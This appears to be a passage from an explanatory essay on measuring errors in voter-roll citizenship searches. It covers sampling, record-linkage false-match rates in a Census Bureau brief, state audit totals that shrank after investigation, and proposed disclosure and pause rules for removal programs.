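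Local error rates can also be well above the statewide average. *Measuring Mistakes*, an analysis of removals in Ohio's 2024 election, put the statewide rate of erroneous removals below 4%, but found rates of 7% in Warren and 9% in Girard. An office that wants a 5-point margin of error for individual counties needs a sample of up to 385 from each.

A sample of flags shows how accurate the search is, but not how many eligible people the office will remove after its other checks. To measure that, the office needs a second sample, drawn from the people it is about to remove. In the example above, that list has 295 names, and a margin of error of 5 percentage points would require investigating 168 of them. With a list that short, the office might as well investigate everyone.

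### Estimating how many people the search missed

Neither sample can show how many ineligible people the search missed. To estimate that number, the office has to investigate people who weren't flagged, and it needs a large sample of them when ineligible people are rare.

In the example, the search misses 25 of the 250 ineligible people, so only about 5 in every million unflagged voters are ineligible. A sample of 385 unflagged voters would almost certainly contain none of them. When a sample of *n* people contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Even for a sample of 10,000, that limit is 300 per million, so the search could have missed as many as 1,500 people, 60 times the real number.

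O'Hara's *Dissecting the "Beginning Analysis" of Noncitizen Voting* cites an analysis of more than 200,000 Pennsylvania registrations that found one incorrect registration. If 200,000 registrations were a random sample of a roll of 5 million, finding one incorrect registration would be consistent with a total of 1 to about 140 on the whole roll.

The office could more easily estimate the share of noncitizens a search catches by running the search on several hundred people whom another agency has recently confirmed to be noncitizens and counting how many it flags. This estimate might be too high, since people with recently confirmed records are probably easier to find than a noncitizen who registered by mistake 20 years ago. Checking registration forms would help too, as it did in Utah's audit.

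### When matching errors could explain the whole result

A search of a huge database can flag so small a share of records that matching errors alone might account for it. In August 2026, the Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* reported more than 24,000 noncitizens among 128 million voter records from 2020, or about 0.019%. President Trump presented the brief as support for his false claim that he had won that election, although the count was too small to have changed the result.

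The brief gives no error rate. In Votebeat's *Experts question new Trump admin analysis claiming noncitizens voted in 2020* (2026), Justin Levitt, an election law specialist who worked in the Biden White House, pointed out that a false positive rate of 0.019% would reduce the total to zero.

The bureau's method improved on a simple SAVE search by using dated naturalization records, which let it exclude about 63,800 voters who had once held green cards but had become citizens before the election. However, it counted people as noncitizens if they had an immigration record and it found no evidence of citizenship in federal files. Gabriel Sterling, who helped investigate noncitizen voting in Georgia, objected that this could include people who became citizens through a parent and never got a certificate. Richer (2026) collected his comments in *The Census Bureau’s Unorthodox Foray Into Voter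 Roll Investigations*.

The bureau may also have linked some voters to the wrong people. Its voter file came from a private company whose president confirmed that it had no Social Security numbers, according to NPR. Without those numbers, the bureau's software links records by name, birth date, sex and address.

The brief cites a test of this software by Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*. They took records with verified Social Security numbers, hid the numbers, and had the software link the records using the other details. They then counted how often it chose the wrong person:

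| Type of search | Wrong links, Medicare records | Wrong links, commercial records |
|---|---|---|
| By address, with name and birth date | 0.005% | 0.185% |
| By name, with birth date | 0.262% | 4.2% |
| By birth date, with name | 0.177% | 6.6% |

The two highest rates are probably misleading. Many records in the commercial files lacked full birth dates, and the software normally uses the last two searches only on records it couldn't link by address.

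If the 0.185% rate applied to the 128 million voters, the bureau would have made about 237,000 wrong links. Most of these would probably have joined one citizen's vote to another citizen's record, which wouldn't affect the count. But if a tenth had joined a citizen's vote to a noncitizen's record, they would have produced about 24,000 false noncitizen voters, the bureau's entire total. At the Medicare rate of 0.005%, the bureau would have made only 6,400 wrong links, and a tenth of those would account for less than 3% of the total.

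The real rate could be near either figure. The voter file was commercial, which suggests a higher rate, but the bureau says it used only its high-confidence links. Levitt is right that the count means little without an error rate. He also noted that most of the error rates in the 2014 test are larger than 0.019%, but that comparison is too simple, because a wrong link adds to the count only if it leads to a noncitizen's record.

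Wrong links in the other direction would have little effect on the count. If 24,000 noncitizens had voted, a 0.185% error rate would have hidden only about 44 of them by linking them to other people. Because citizens far outnumber noncitizens, random matching errors tend to inflate the count of noncitizen voters. Clerical errors in vote records, like those researchers found in Philadelphia, could inflate it further by recording votes for people who never voted.

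State audits have found far fewer noncitizen voters than the brief lists. The brief lists 400 in Georgia in 2020, but the state's 2024 audit found fewer than a dozen who had ever voted there. It lists 100 in Utah, where the state's audit found 13 who had voted since 2018. Part of the gap could be noncitizens who left the rolls before the audits or whom the audits missed.

A random sample of 379 of the bureau's 24,000 cases would be enough to estimate precision within 5 percentage points, if investigators could resolve them. There may be no good substitute for investigating cases. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), another Census Bureau paper, argues that it is probably impossible in general to estimate linkage errors without examples whose true answers are known. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, asked the bureau for the details of the 400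 alleged cases so that his office could investigate them.

Trump predicted that the total would "explode" once the bureau had analyzed the remaining 32 million votes. By the brief's figures, about 13 million of those votes aren't in the voter file. The other 19 million or so may be harder to link, and if so, they would add more errors as well as more cases.

Surveys can also misclassify enough people to distort estimates about a small group. One study estimated from a large national survey that 14% of noncitizens were registered to vote, but critics argued in Good Authority's *Trump wants to investigate purported mass voter fraud* that measurement error could explain the whole result. If a survey reaches 19,500 citizens and 500 noncitizens, and one citizen in 1,000 ticks the wrong citizenship box, about 20 citizens will appear among the noncitizens. If all 20 are registered, nearly 4% of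 the apparent noncitizens will be registered even if no real noncitizen is.

### Totals that shrank on investigation

The Center for Election Innovation & Research spent about four months reviewing what states had disclosed about noncitizen voting. Its executive director, David Becker, told Parks (2025), in *Despite grand claims, a new report shows noncitizen voting hasn’t materialized*, that the numbers tended to fall as officials investigated and the election passed. In a February 2026 update quoted in *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, the center said the numbers had fallen in every case it examined. Outdated, incomplete or badly matched data usually explained at least some of the initial flags.

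Two of these examples come from states, and the third is a similar case from a county:

| Search | First number | Later number |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2024 | 1,930 potential noncitizen voters | just over 100 under investigation |
| Alabama, 2024 | 3,251 possible noncitizens | 186 noncitizens found by January 2026 |
| Maricopa County, Arizona, 2021 | 34,278 problematic registrations | 37 |

The Alabama update comes from Declare's *Non-citizen Voter Roll Investigation*, a list of state and county audits. The Maricopa search covered more than citizenship. The firm Cyber Ninjas had used commercial data without consistent identifying numbers. Richer, who oversaw the county's response, says staff checked every record.

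Dividing the second number by the first does not give precision, because an investigation in Texas may not have proved that anyone was a noncitizen, and Alabama's 186 people may not all have been on its first list. A confirmed count is also a minimum, because officials can't always prove that someone isn't a citizen. The review also depends on what states choose to disclose. Eighteen states had disclosed no cases, which could mean they found none or never looked.

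Even so, the first numbers were clearly poor estimates, and corrections don't fully repair the damage because, according to the center, the smaller, corrected numbers generally get far less public attention. Officials could avoid much of this by investigating a sample before they announce a total.

### What a program should publish

A program that can cancel registrations should publish enough for outsiders to check its results:

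- how many people it searched, flagged, cleared at each step and removed, and how many cases are unresolved
- which fields had to match, how closely, and how old the underlying records were
- the latest precision estimate, with its upper and lower bounds and an account of how the office drew the sample
- how many notices went out, came back undeliverable or got an answer, and how many people later restored their registrations
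- separate results for each county and for groups likely to have more errors, such as naturalized citizens

Most of this is ordinary record-keeping, and none of it requires publishing the names of flagged people. The American Statistical Association (2026), which called on the Census Bureau to withdraw its brief, noted that the bureau's standards already require it to share the documentation needed to replicate an analysis. The bureau's 2014 test shows that it can publish detailed error rates without identifying anyone.

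Election offices need more detail than the public does. Joffe-Block and Parks reported that DHS wouldn't tell Nevada which details it had matched for 185 voters. A USCIS official said the state already had the public voter list that the agency had used. But that list didn't include the immigration records matched to those voters, which DHS could have shared confidentially.

### When to pause removals

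An office should decide in advance how low precision can fall before it stops removing people. That minimum depends on how much worse it considers wrongly removing an eligible voter than leaving an ineligible person on the roll. If wrongful removal is nine times as bad, at least 90% of removals should be correct. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough. Parks notes that many conservatives say even one noncitizen vote is too many, and someone who takes that view might accept lower precision than a voting rights group would.

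If the rule required 90% of removals to be correct, the office in the first example would have to pause, because only 76% of its removals would be correct even with all three safeguards working. To reach 90%, its second source would have to clear about 86% of the false flags instead of 60%.

The rule should use the lower bound, which counts unresolved cases as errors. If it used the upper bound, an office could avoid a pause by leaving difficult cases unresolved. On the Texas list, for example, the upper bound is still 79% because so many cases are unresolved. However, using the lower bound will pause some good programs because their cases are hard to prove. With a sample of 385, a result near 90% also has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a program close to the limit could pass one month and fail the next by chance.

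Officials also shouldn't be able to change the accuracy target quietly. According to The Washington Times, the 98% accuracy that USCIS reported for SAVE's manual checks met the agency's target only because the agency had lowered it.

During a pause, the office would keep investigating but leave flagged voters on the roll with full voting rights. It would resume removals only after fixing the cause of the errors and checking a new sample.

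The main risk of waiting is that some noncitizens might vote. Audits in Utah, Alabama and Yavapai County, Arizona, found 243 noncitizens, of whom 42 had voted at least once. If the 225 ineligible people in the example had voted at the same rate, and all those who had ever voted did so again, they would cast about 39 unlawful votes during a pause lasting through one election. The real number would probably be lower, since those 42 people had voted at some point over several elections.

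Removing people without a pause would also keep some eligible people from voting. If half of the wrongly removed people tried to vote and none could restore their registration in time, 35 eligible people would lose their vote with all three safeguards working, and 125 would with only the notice working. So by a simple count of votes, a pause prevents about as much harm as it causes when the safeguards work well, and far more when they don't.

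The office can reduce the drawbacks of waiting by exempting cases with strong independent evidence. If a voter recently marked "not a citizen" on the registration form and has no later naturalization record, a clerk could contact them and finish the case during the pause. About half of the noncitizens in Utah's audit had marked their forms that way.
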